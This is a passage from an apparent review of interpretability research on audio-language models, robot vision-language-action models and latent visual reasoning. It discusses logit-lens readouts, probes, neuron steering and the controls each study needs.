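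The results don't fully support that conclusion. Guessing would give about 25% accuracy on four news topics and 50% on reviews, so an accuracy near zero means the models had mostly stopped giving valid answers. The deletion of word directions also continued while the models were writing, which may have left them unable to write any answer, even if they had understood the input. The experiment shows that the models need these directions, but it doesn't show that they need them for an internal transcript.

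### Pitch, emotion and other things a transcript lacks

Both models keep some of the information that a transcript leaves out. Billa trained probes for loudness and pitch at nine layers:

| Model | Loudness (R²), first to last layer | Pitch (R²), first to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.63 → 0.48 |
| Ultravox | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.31 |

The models may make little use of information about pitch and loudness. On the emotion task, a cascade that received only words was right 51.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 39.8% for Ultravox, though the cascade had a newer language model. Deleting the directions for pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only about 3 points. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell by 18 points, but it fell by 24 when Billa deleted a larger number of random directions, so the drop may not be specific to pitch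 and loudness.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested this with recordings that had the same or nearly the same words but a different delivery. In some, a speaker said a sentence as either a question or a statement. In others, actors spoke it with different emotions. Each of four models answered from the transcript alone, from the audio, and from the transcript with a written note about the delivery. The researchers then calculated how much of the note's benefit the audio provided:

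recovery = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

If a model recognized 20% of the questions from the transcript, 80% with the note and 40% from the audio, the audio would recover 20 of the 60 percentage points gained with the note, or 33%. On questions and statements, three of the models recovered 30% to 36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing. It answered "statement" for every recording, even though a linear probe could perfectly separate its hidden states for questions from those for statements.

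In eight of the 11 usable combinations of model and dataset, the logit lens could distinguish the types of delivery in the late layers. In seven of those eight, the answers expressed only part of the difference. Two of the four combinations that didn't fit this pattern came from Phi-4-multimodal, whose audio encoder had already lost much of the emotion.

Peng and Nuchged also edited the hidden state from which the model takes its answer, adding the average difference between the hidden states for two types of delivery. This shifted the answer probabilities in the expected direction in all 18 tests. In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni's recognition of angry speech rose from 37% to 100%. But strong edits could also make a model call neutral speech angry, so the edits push the model toward one answer instead of restoring its ability to tell the two apart. LLaVA had a similar problem with absent lamps,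 always answering "yes" even though its hidden states differed.

The attribute can also appear partway through the network and then disappear. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 500 clips for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal making a sound. It applied the logit lens at the end of prompts such as "The speaker's gender is" and checked whether the correct label scored above the alternatives. For clips that a model got right, the correct label scored highest more often with depth, but for clips it got wrong, the frequency peaked at some earlier layer and then fell.

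Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because the last layer determines whether the answer counts as right. The earlier peak is more informative because it means the correct label was sometimes ahead before later layers reversed the order. Yang and colleagues tried to use this by taking the state from the layer where the correct label did best and adding it back five layers later. An older DeSTA model's accuracy on animal sounds rose from roughly 19% by about three percentage points, a relative gain of 16.3%.

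The final token seems to get most of its information directly from the audio. When Yang and colleagues blocked it from attending to the audio positions, accuracy usually fell markedly, even though the words before it could still attend to them. Yet *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) found that probes on prompt tokens could identify spoken commands with 80.5% to 86.8% accuracy in three other models, and that such information was present even when the models answered wrongly. The two results are compatible if the prompt tokens contain the information in a form that the final token does not use, though the difference in models may also matter.

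Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found neurons that represent the same attribute, such as an emotion or a spoken language, in both audio and text (*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*). The overlap between audio and text varied across three models. Deactivating the neurons impaired the models' predictions, and steering the neurons changed the predictions.

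### Readouts from sounds in Qwen3-Omni

Music, animal calls and machine noise have no transcript, but the model could still represent them in words. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the audio positions of the 48-layer Qwen3-Omni. They used 140 clips with multiple-choice questions, mostly about sounds other than speech. At layers 17 to 38, they recorded the best rank that each option's first token reached at any audio position, and took the option with the best rank as the readout's answer.

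The audio came before the question, so the printed options could not affect its hidden states. But the lens may rank some words highly regardless of the sound, as it does with text. To separate this bias from the effect of the sound, Fan and colleagues kept the question and options exactly the same and replaced only the audio:

| Audio | Readout picks the correct option | Median rank of the correct option |
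|---|---|---|
| The real clip | 40.0% | 2,297 |
| Another clip of the same category | 32.2% | 5,040 |
| Silence | 21.8% | 26,241 |

The percentages correct for an uneven spread of answers across the four options, so chance is 25%. The comparison with silence somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the silent input covered fewer positions and so gave each word fewer chances to rank well. The mismatched clips had nearly as many positions as the real ones, and the two still differed by about 8 points, which is more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.015). The sound therefore influences the readout. But the lens picks the wrong option for most clips, and the correct word's median rank of 2,297 is much too low for an inspector to notice it in a short list.

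In the most striking example in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, which is far from typical, the question was which president was forced to resign. When asked to transcribe the clip, the model produced only a meaningless fragment, and its description mentioned a president and a senator but no scandal. Yet at the audio positions, "water", "gate", "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" each reached rank 1. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a chain of reasoning from the event to the person.

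The speaker may have said some of these words. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, a failed transcription doesn't rule this out, because the model could have recognized a word internally without transcribing it. "Scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers, which looks more like recognition than multi-step reasoning. "Nixon" was also one of the printed options, although the audio positions could not attend to it. A second example, about the Kennedy assassination, is even weaker because the model's own transcript already contained "assassination" and "President John F."

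Many readouts were in Chinese, although the clips and questions were in English. Among top-ranked tokens that were real words, 38.5% were Chinese and 52.6% English. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first for 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so the Chinese words reflect the sound and are not just frequent tokens. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model holds concepts independent of any language. The lens alone cannot confirm this, because it shows only which output words are closest. The same limit applies to the English readouts of Chinese text that Wu and colleagues studied.

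The relevant concept appeared at only 4% to 30% of a clip's audio positions, including 5 of 34 in the Kennedy clip. Sampling a few positions would often miss it, and averaging over all of them would hide it. Taking the best rank across positions avoids this, but it also gives irrelevant words more chances to rank highly, so the audio-swap control is essential.

Fan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model uses its audio states. They chose ten clips that it answered correctly with the audio but incorrectly when the audio features were set to zero. They then copied the states at the audio positions from the normal run into the run without sound, in one group of layers at a time:

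| Layers patched | Correct answers restored |
|---|---|
| Early (first 35% of the network) | 10 of 10 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 |
| Late (last 20%) | 0 of 10 |

By the late layers, the text positions apparently already contain the audio information needed for the answer. Patching the text positions in the middle layers also restored nine answers, so much of the transfer happens by then. But the patches copied whole hidden states, so they do not show that the model used "scandal" or any other word in the readout.

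The states also contain details that the model leaves out of its own descriptions. Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni describe clips without mentioning emotion, then asked it the same questions, giving it either the sound or the description. When the model heard one recording of a roar, "lion" appeared in its middle layers and it answered correctly, but it answered "wolf" when given the description. Across 1,000 clips, answers from the sound were 7.6 points more accurate than answers from the description.

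A sound also occurs at a particular time, which the word for it does not convey. In *From Semantics to Readout*, Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni to say when an event, such as a dog barking, occurs in a clip. They updated only the language model's weights, leaving the audio encoder and connector fixed. The average overlap between the predicted and actual times rose from 0.37 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also adapted LatentLens to find the audio tokens most similar to the phrase for the event, and these tokens were at similar times before and after training. The model had therefore already represented the event at particular moments before training, but used that information poorly in its answers.

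Ma and colleagues also inserted single audio states into a text prompt to have the model name the sound. Its answers were closer to the correct event after training. By combining audio states from the model before or after training with the later layers of the other version, they traced most of this improvement to the later layers rather than the audio states. A model may therefore fail to describe a sound because of its later layers, even if the audio state contains the answer.

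### The same question, spoken and written

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that all four models they tested did worse on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. If speech became text inside the model, the two should be equally easy. On four kinds of reasoning problem, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% in writing and 59.9% in speech. Most of the difference came from problems about chains of truth-tellers and liars, such as whether Rashida tells the truth if she says that Michaela lies. On those problems, the score fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, about what guessing would give. On the other three kinds, it fell by 0 to 8 points.

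Misheard names may be part of the reason, since one wrong name can break the chain. When Hsu and colleagues transcribed a sample with Whisper, the word error rate was 9.7% on these problems and about 3% on the others. But in a separate test on the same four kinds of problem, a cascade with Whisper scored 71.5%, compared with 61.5% for direct speech and 74.1% for the original text. The recordings were therefore clear enough for most of the questions, and much of the loss happened inside the model.

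Hsu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare speech and text layer by layer. CKA requires matching pairs of states, but a spoken word covers more positions than a written one, so they first aligned the two. They computed the cosine similarity between every speech state and every text state, then used dynamic time warping to find the best path through the resulting table of similarities without going backward in time. They averaged the speech states matched to the same text token and computed CKA for every combination of a speech layer and a text layer.

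In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the similarity between speech and text representations was low in the early layers and rose in the middle, where each speech layer resembled several text layers about equally well. Shuffling the text positions lowered the similarity. A stricter check, which compared whole questions without aligning their tokens, gave mixed results, so the evidence for matching structure depends partly on the alignment step.

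The next step was to follow the answer. At each layer, Hsu and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate a margin:

margin = probability of the correct answer − probability of the wrong answer

Qwen2.5-Omni was given 1,000 reasoning problems in both writing and speech. It solved 508 in both forms, 233 only in writing, 107 only in speech, and 152 in neither. Over the last six layers, the margin for text was on average 0.14 higher than for speech on the problems solved only in writing, and 0.23 lower on those solved only in speech. States with similar structure in the middle layers can therefore lead to different answers.

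It is less certain that the problem starts in the late layers. The researchers had sorted the problems by which form gave the right answer, so the margins were likely to differ near the output. The logit lens may also show little at the answer position until the model has nearly computed its answer, even if the cause lies earlier. Hsu and colleagues say that these comparisons show where a difference appears but don't establish its cause.

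They also tested whether more widely spread attention over speech could be a cause. In the late layers, it typically took 3.7 times as many speech tokens as text tokens to account for 90% of the attention. Concentrating the attention on fewer speech tokens made the model favor one answer more strongly, but not specifically the correct one.

Shortening the speech gave ambiguous results. Playing it 1.2 times as fast fixed 113 of the 233 errors, but across all 1,000 problems it corrected 151 answers and made 129 correct ones wrong, a net gain that could be due to chance. Merging similar speech tokens fixed 99 of the 233 but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Many of these answers apparently change with any disturbance, so the number of errors fixed is weak evidence of what caused them.

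By contrast, Qwen2-Audio showed little similarity between speech and text until the last speech layers. Its performance gap was 43 points on a test of general knowledge but only 2 points on the reasoning problems. The model solved fewer than half of a sample of 300 problems in either form, so the small gap is not a sign of good speech processing.

Models can do better with speech than with text when the delivery matters. On a test where stress, intonation or background sound can affect the answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone. Some of this advantage came from formatting, because the scoring program couldn't read about a tenth of the model's answers to the written version.

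Fan and colleagues studied where Qwen3-Omni fails, using 87 trivia questions that it answered correctly when they were written but not when they were spoken. The correct answer appeared in the middle layers for 83% of the written questions and 62% of the spoken ones. For some spoken questions, the model apparently never retrieved the fact. For others, the correct answer ranked first in the middle layers, but the model still gave a wrong one.

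## How robot actions are represented

Ordinary language describes the exact movement of a robot arm poorly, so the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that control robots have to produce something other than ordinary words. They do this in two main ways.

### Action tokens and action networks

OpenVLA, an open robot model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, describes each movement with seven numbers: three for the shift of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA writes each number as an action token for one of 256 bins. If a number can range from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. Developers usually reassign vocabulary entries that are rare in text to movements. The output step scores these entries alongside words, and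 software converts the chosen ones back into numbers.

The logit lens can therefore list action tokens, but only as codes. OpenVLA's code for 0.428 could mean a sideways shift or a rotation, depending on which of the seven numbers the model is producing. In π0-FAST, another model with action tokens, the codes come from a compression scheme, so one code may not correspond to a single number.

The other approach adds a separate action network that outputs continuous numbers. π0.5, for example, pairs the image-and-text model PaliGemma with an action network of 300 million parameters, which draws on PaliGemma's states through attention and produces 50 successive movements at once. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe the training method, called flow matching. It mixes a correct sequence of movements x₁ with random noise x₀:

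x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The number *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct movements). The network receives x_t, *t* and the language model's states *o*, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the correct movements:

L = average of ‖v(x_t, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

To control the robot, the network starts from noise and repeatedly adds a small fraction of its prediction *v*. If one number starts at 0.8 and the correct value is 0.2, a perfect network predicts −0.6, and ten steps of −0.06 bring the number to 0.2.

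A vocabulary readout does not apply directly to an action network like the one in π0.5. That network's hidden states have 1,024 numbers and PaliGemma's have 2,048, so PaliGemma's unembedding matrix does not fit. Jin and colleagues say the logit lens does not carry over to VLAs because their actions are not words. This is true of the action network, but the language model inside a VLA still has a vocabulary.

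### Labeling neurons with words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used that vocabulary to label individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. The output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each neuron *i* has a fixed vector wᵢ, called its value vector, and the input *x* determines only its weight fᵢ(x). Since the layer adds these weighted vectors to the residual stream, multiplying wᵢ by the unembedding matrix W_U gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as the neuron's label. Labeling a neuron this way requires no images or instructions, but the label describes only what the neuron adds when it is active. It does not show when the neuron is active or whether later layers use what it adds.

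To find out whether robot training erases these labels, Häon and colleagues compared the robot model π0 with PaliGemma, the model it was built from. They randomly chose ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers in both models and inspected each vector's top 30 tokens. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of those tokens shared a pattern, and the pattern as semantic unless a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters. Meaningful and semantic patterns were about as common after robot training as before. In the robot model, one vector's top tokens included "tough" and "strength", and another's included first names such as "javier" and "jorge".

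Ten vectors are a small sample of a layer. If half of a layer's vectors had semantic patterns, a sample of ten could easily contain from three to seven of them. The totals of 180 vectors per model are more reliable. But the first names probably play no part in moving objects, so some of these meanings may survive only because changing them would not have improved the model's performance in robot training.

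Häon and colleagues also counted how many of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens. In both π0 and OpenVLA, action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top tokens at every layer and were most common in the last. This is more than an even spread would give in OpenVLA, where the 256 action tokens are 0.8% of the 32,000 vocabulary entries. They conclude that the models work on their movements from the earliest layers onward. However, robot training also changes the unembedding vectors of the action tokens, so these tokens could enter an early value vector's top 100 even if the value vector itself stayed the same.

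The paper also reports that training changed fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons to predict actions. The rest do not necessarily compute in words, because a neuron can keep its verbal label but become active in different situations, and this change would not be visible in its value vector.

### Steering a robot with word-labeled neurons

To test whether these neurons affect movement, Häon and colleagues replaced the weights fᵢ(x) of a chosen group with a constant and left the other neurons unchanged. They first tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. They hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons with labels related to "fast" or "slow", set the constant to values from 2 to 20, and ran each task ten times per setting. The gripper's displacement was on average 27.73% larger with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow"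 ones, and up to 148.54% larger in some settings.

This compares two interventions with each other, not with the model's normal behavior, so the "slow" neurons could have slowed the arm without the "fast" neurons speeding it up. The physical trials suggest something similar.

In those trials, π0-FAST controlled a UR5 robot arm. Häon and colleagues trained the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket at low, medium and high heights, and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The written instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then activated six neurons for "low", "high", "slow" or "fast" and compared the results with three baselines: no intervention, activating six random neurons, and adding words such as "low" to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

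The "low" neurons gave the lowest movements and the "slow" neurons the slowest, while "high" and "fast" gave results close to normal. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. The random neurons made little difference, but all the random trials used the same six neurons, which is a weak control. Adding words to the prompt had less effect than steering. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, and the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each step.

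Some of the neurons also directly raised the scores of action tokens. One of the six "slow" neurons had four action tokens among its top ten, and one of the "fast" neurons had two. In the simulations, the action token for 0.428 ranked second for one "up" neuron. Activating such a neuron can change the movement by raising the score of a particular action token, without using the concept of slowness or height. This may also help explain why "up" neurons from the second half of OpenVLA's layers moved the arm much farther than those from the first half (0.086 compared with 0.007).

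Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested fixed steering on four sets of LIBERO tasks. They used ten OpenVLA neurons with labels close to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" or "backward". These are the average shares of tasks that the robot completed:

| Steering strength | Height test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
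| None | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |

Steering strengths of 5 and 10 barely changed the average height or speed. At 20, the robot failed most tasks, the average height fell slightly in all four sets, and the average speed rose in two and fell in two. Neurons for both "up" and "down" are a poor choice for raising an arm, so this test does not closely repeat the earlier one, but it shows that strong steering can change movement by disrupting the task. Häon and colleagues' simulations included a strength of 20 and measured displacement rather than success, so disruption may account for some of their largest effects.

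Babu and colleagues also built controllers that adjusted the steering strength during each run. These kept the average success rate between 71% and 76%, but average height and speed again stayed close to those of the unsteered model.

The steering tests show that some neurons with verbal labels can slow or lower a robot's movements, but not that the model normally uses those neurons to choose a speed or height. Researchers could test this by deactivating the "slow" neurons while the robot performs a task that requires slow movement.

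### Whether the instruction guides the movement

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied how five VLAs use whole instructions, mostly in simulation. In one test, they removed the instruction. The scene often makes the task clear in LIBERO's Object tasks, while in the Goal tasks the same scene allows several goals.

| Model | Object tasks, with → without instruction | Goal tasks, with → without instruction |
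|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | Not reported |

The first four models depended on the instruction much more when the scene did not determine the goal. Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed completely even on the Object tasks, though it completed many easy tasks from another benchmark.

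A model can need an instruction without following its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the name of the object in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the arm ended up. Linear probes on the late layers of all five models could still identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, so the models contained this information but often did not act on it.

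Wulff and Cangelosi examined which words matter in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: with synonyms, with more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), with reversed directions ("right" for "left"), with the names of absent objects, or by deleting the text. They then estimated how much the flow-matching loss would change if a layer of the action network received its original hidden state again. Testing every layer with activation patching takes many runs, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

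effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · gradient of the loss

Here *a* is the layer's hidden state, and the gradient gives the change in loss for a small change in each of its numbers. In both models, reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, it had about the same effect as replacing the noun with a synonym, which suggests that the action network makes little use of exactly which object the instruction names.

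The approximation worked well for GR00T, where its results correlated at 0.95 with those of activation patching. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09, and at several layers the effects of reversed directions had opposite signs. Activation patching still found large effects there, so direction words seem to affect π0.5, but the approximation's ranking of words and layers is unreliable for that model.

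These results do not show whether either model interprets directions correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the predicted movement with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, the loss rises whether the model correctly predicts a reach for the right plate or predicts some other, incorrect movement.

In GR00T, reversing a direction also left the arrangement of hidden states almost unchanged, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), even though it had a large effect on the loss. A small change in a hidden state can therefore greatly affect movement.

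Another experiment by Grant and colleagues is better evidence that the language model can determine the task. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that allowed several goals. They added a single direction to PaliGemma's hidden states at the filler positions in layer 2. This direction was the average difference between the states for the true instruction and those for the filler. π0.5 completed the intended task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the true instruction and 12 with the filler alone. It completed the intended task in only 6 runs with a random direction and 2 with edits for another task.

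Related edits also worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action network. The edits used instruction states recorded in the same scene, so they restored a goal the model could already carry out. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the edits could override a competing instruction.

### Replaying and averaging the action network's states

The action network seems to hold more information about positions and movement than the language model does. Grant and colleagues trained probes to predict the robot's state from the hidden states of both parts of SmolVLA. Probes on the action network reached 58% of the accuracy (R²) possible with the true state, compared with 13% for probes on the language model.

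Grant and colleagues also recorded the internal states of π0.5's action network during one task, then used them to replace the network's states at every step of another task. The robot followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, while random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect. In tests on a physical robot, the researchers made the recording and then moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, even when nothing was there. The researchers conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

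However, the recorded states replaced the network's own states at all 50 action positions in the last two of its 18 layers. The robot's movements come almost directly from the states in these layers. Inserting the recorded states would therefore largely repeat the recorded movement, whether that movement was originally based on coordinates, the object's appearance or a verbal description. Without the replacement, the robot moved to the object's new position, so the model can use what the cameras show.

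The 50 action positions also explain why averaging can destroy information. Suppose the gripper value is 1 (open) for the first 25 movements and −1 (closed) for the other 25. The average is 0, which no longer shows when to close the gripper. Grant and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild hidden states from a few features. One kind rebuilt each position separately. The other rebuilt the average over all positions and wrote the same result back to each one. These are the average shares of tasks completed:

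| Model | Each position separately | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5, averaging the states across positions removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The SAE's error was still low because it was reconstructing only the average. SmolVLA and GR00T did about equally well with or without averaging, and X-VLA did better with it, so the states at different positions are probably more alike in these three models.

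The collapse also depends on how the reconstruction is used. OpenVLA-OFT did not collapse when Grant and colleagues added the reconstruction to the original states as a correction, instead of replacing the states with it. The original states presumably supplied the differences between positions that the average lacked.

Another reason action tokens are sensitive to small errors is that a slight error can push a number into the wrong bin, and such errors add up over successive movements. Jin and colleagues' sparse autoencoder for layer 16 of OpenVLA reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the hidden states, but replacing the hidden states with its output reduced the robot's success from 68% to zero. π0.5, which produces continuous output, kept at least 95% success in the same kind of test.

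### How much of the control is verbal

Grant and colleagues also labeled PaliGemma's feed-forward neurons inside π0.5. The share associated with verbs of motion, such as "pick" and "push", rose from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last, and the share associated with the gripper's state rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. At face value, this suggests that the model gradually shifts from describing the scene to planning the movement in words.

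But in the last layer, the five robot-related categories covered 97% of all neurons. Häon and colleagues had found neurons for first names in a closely related model, so the labeling probably put many neurons in categories that fit them poorly. Jin and colleagues also point out that π0.5 discards the output of PaliGemma's last layer before the action network produces movements. The neurons in that layer with the highest share of motion verbs therefore cannot affect the robot.

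Meaning learned from text clearly survives robot training, and the goal edits show that hidden states derived from an instruction can select the task. There is much weaker evidence that the computation that turns a goal into exact movements corresponds to words. None of these studies measures what share of it does, and in π0.5 most of it may happen in the action network, which has no vocabulary.

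Jin and colleagues' work on this network shows that researchers can change a movement without a verbal label for it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the network's states and strengthened single features by half while the robot moved a bowl. The robot lifted the bowl an average of 6.1 centimeters higher with one feature, picked at random, and 7.2 centimeters higher with another, picked by its activity. Every run at that strength succeeded. A person can describe the effect as "lift higher" only after watching the robot, because neither feature comes with a verbal description.

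## Reasoning in images and hidden states instead of words

A model may connect ideas while it processes a picture or a recording, as Qwen3-Omni perhaps did when "Nixon" ranked first at its audio positions. This computation has to fit into one pass through the layers. For longer problems, a model can produce an intermediate result and use it as new input. Most models write such results in words, a method called chain of thought.

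Developers have tried two alternatives to reasoning in words. A model can draw or edit a picture and then process it, or it can feed one of its hidden states back in as the next input, which researchers call continuous latent reasoning. People can look at the picture, but the hidden state is only a list of numbers.

### Pictures as visible steps

In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested two image-generating models, Anole and MVoT, on planning a route through a maze. MVoT succeeded in 11% of cases and Anole in 1%. An ordinary vision-language model succeeded in 6% without training on the task and in 72% after training to give the route directly. Yang and colleagues argue that learning to generate pixels can weaken a model's reasoning, but the models also differ in other ways that could explain these scores.

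Other systems edit the original picture. DeepEyes, for example, enlarges part of a photograph and processes the enlarged version. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepEyes scored 90.0% on V-Star, a test of small details in large photographs, compared with 83.3% for a latent reasoning model called Monet. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) reports a smaller gap between the two models, 81.2% to 79.1%, which is only four of the test's 191 questions. A person can tell from the enlarged crop which part of the photograph the model examined, but not what it concluded.

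### How continuous latent reasoning works

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is a method for text models that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed at Meta. The two kinds of step differ in what the model receives next:

written step: next input = embedding of the token chosen from softmax(W_U h)

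latent step: next input = h

Here *h* is the final hidden state at the current position. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%. If the model writes "left", the next input is the embedding of that word, which doesn't include the 45% for "right". Feeding *h* back instead can preserve both options. With either input, the model runs through all its layers again, so it can carry out more operations in sequence than one pass allows.

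In Hao and colleagues' experiments, a start marker follows the question. The model then takes a fixed number of latent steps, and after an end marker it answers in words.

There are no ready-made examples of good latent steps to train on, so the training begins with written solutions:

1. The model learns from complete written solutions.
2. One or two latent steps replace the first written step, and the model learns to predict the rest of the solution.
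3. Latent steps replace the first two written steps, then the first three, until only the answer remains in words.

The loss covers only the text after the latent steps. Gradients pass back through those steps, so training can adjust them to make that text more probable, but the loss doesn't reward a latent step for encoding the sentence it replaced. A related method, CODI, adds such a reward by training the model to match, at certain steps, the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

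Hao and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic problems that require finding a path through statements about how made-up concepts are related:

| Version | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Gradual training, pause tokens instead of latent steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |
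| Gradual training, nothing instead of latent steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent steps without gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Pause tokens are fillers that give the model extra positions to compute in, but they don't feed a result back as input. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did both versions that used the gradual training schedule without latent steps. The schedule therefore explains nearly all of that gain. On GSM8k, Coconut beat the pause tokens by 10 points, so feeding hidden states back did help with math.

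Hao and colleagues also interrupted the latent steps on ProsQA and had the model continue in words. In one problem, the most probable concept after the first step was "lempus", with probability 0.33. After the second step it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with probability 0.87. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, which keeps several paths open instead of committing to one. The latent states may well contain several options, but since pause tokens did almost as well, the model does not need such a search in the fed-back states to reach high accuracy on these problems.

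### Latent steps trained on pictures

Yang and colleagues' method, Mirage, brings latent steps to vision-language models. Its training examples include a helper image that makes the problem easier, such as the maze with the correct route drawn in red arrows. The model's own features for the patches of this image are averaged into a few vectors, which serve as targets for the latent steps. The first stage of training minimizes

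L = L_visual + γ L_text

where L_visual measures the difference in direction between the latent states and their targets, L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, and γ sets the balance. The second stage drops L_visual. The model then produces latent states without targets, and the loss covers only the text before and after them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, can follow. When the trained model is in use, it has no helper image.

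*Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes its targets from the original picture. If the question is about a sign in the background, the model, LVR, learns to reproduce the image encoder's vectors for the region with the sign. During training, it receives the correct vectors as input for each next step, but in use it has to continue from its own output, which may be inaccurate. Monet's targets are instead the hidden states of a teacher model that receives the helper images. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses no such targets, and its model learns useful visual tokens during training.

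### Gains with several possible causes

Mirage planned 76% of the maze routes correctly, compared with 72% for the same model trained only on the answers. The model scored 6% before training, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on the task.

LVR's reported gain is also uncertain because results differ between evaluations by as much as the gain itself. Its developers report 71.7% on MMVP, a test with pairs of similar pictures, compared with 66.7% for the original Qwen2.5-VL. Park and colleagues measured 71.0% for LVR and 70.3% for the original model. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured only 64.2% for LVR in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*.

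Even a reliable gain would not prove that the model reasons in its latent states, because the method changes several things at once:

| Possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Further training on the same examples | Train the model on them without latent steps |
| Extra computation | Train it with pause tokens instead of latent steps |
| Start and end markers that change how the model answers | Keep the markers and remove the latent states |
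| Visual content in the latent states | Insert latent states from another picture and check whether the answer shifts to match it |

In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the first control to models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The original model averaged 63.5% on four benchmarks. Ordinary training raised this to 65.8%, and training with latent steps on matched data raised it to 66.5–67.8%, depending on the method. Ordinary training alone therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with each latent method.

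*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applied the second control to LanteRn, a model that learns from cropped regions of the input picture. LanteRn scored 79% both with pause tokens and with latent states computed directly from the correct crop, which are better than any the model would produce itself.

### Replacing the latent states

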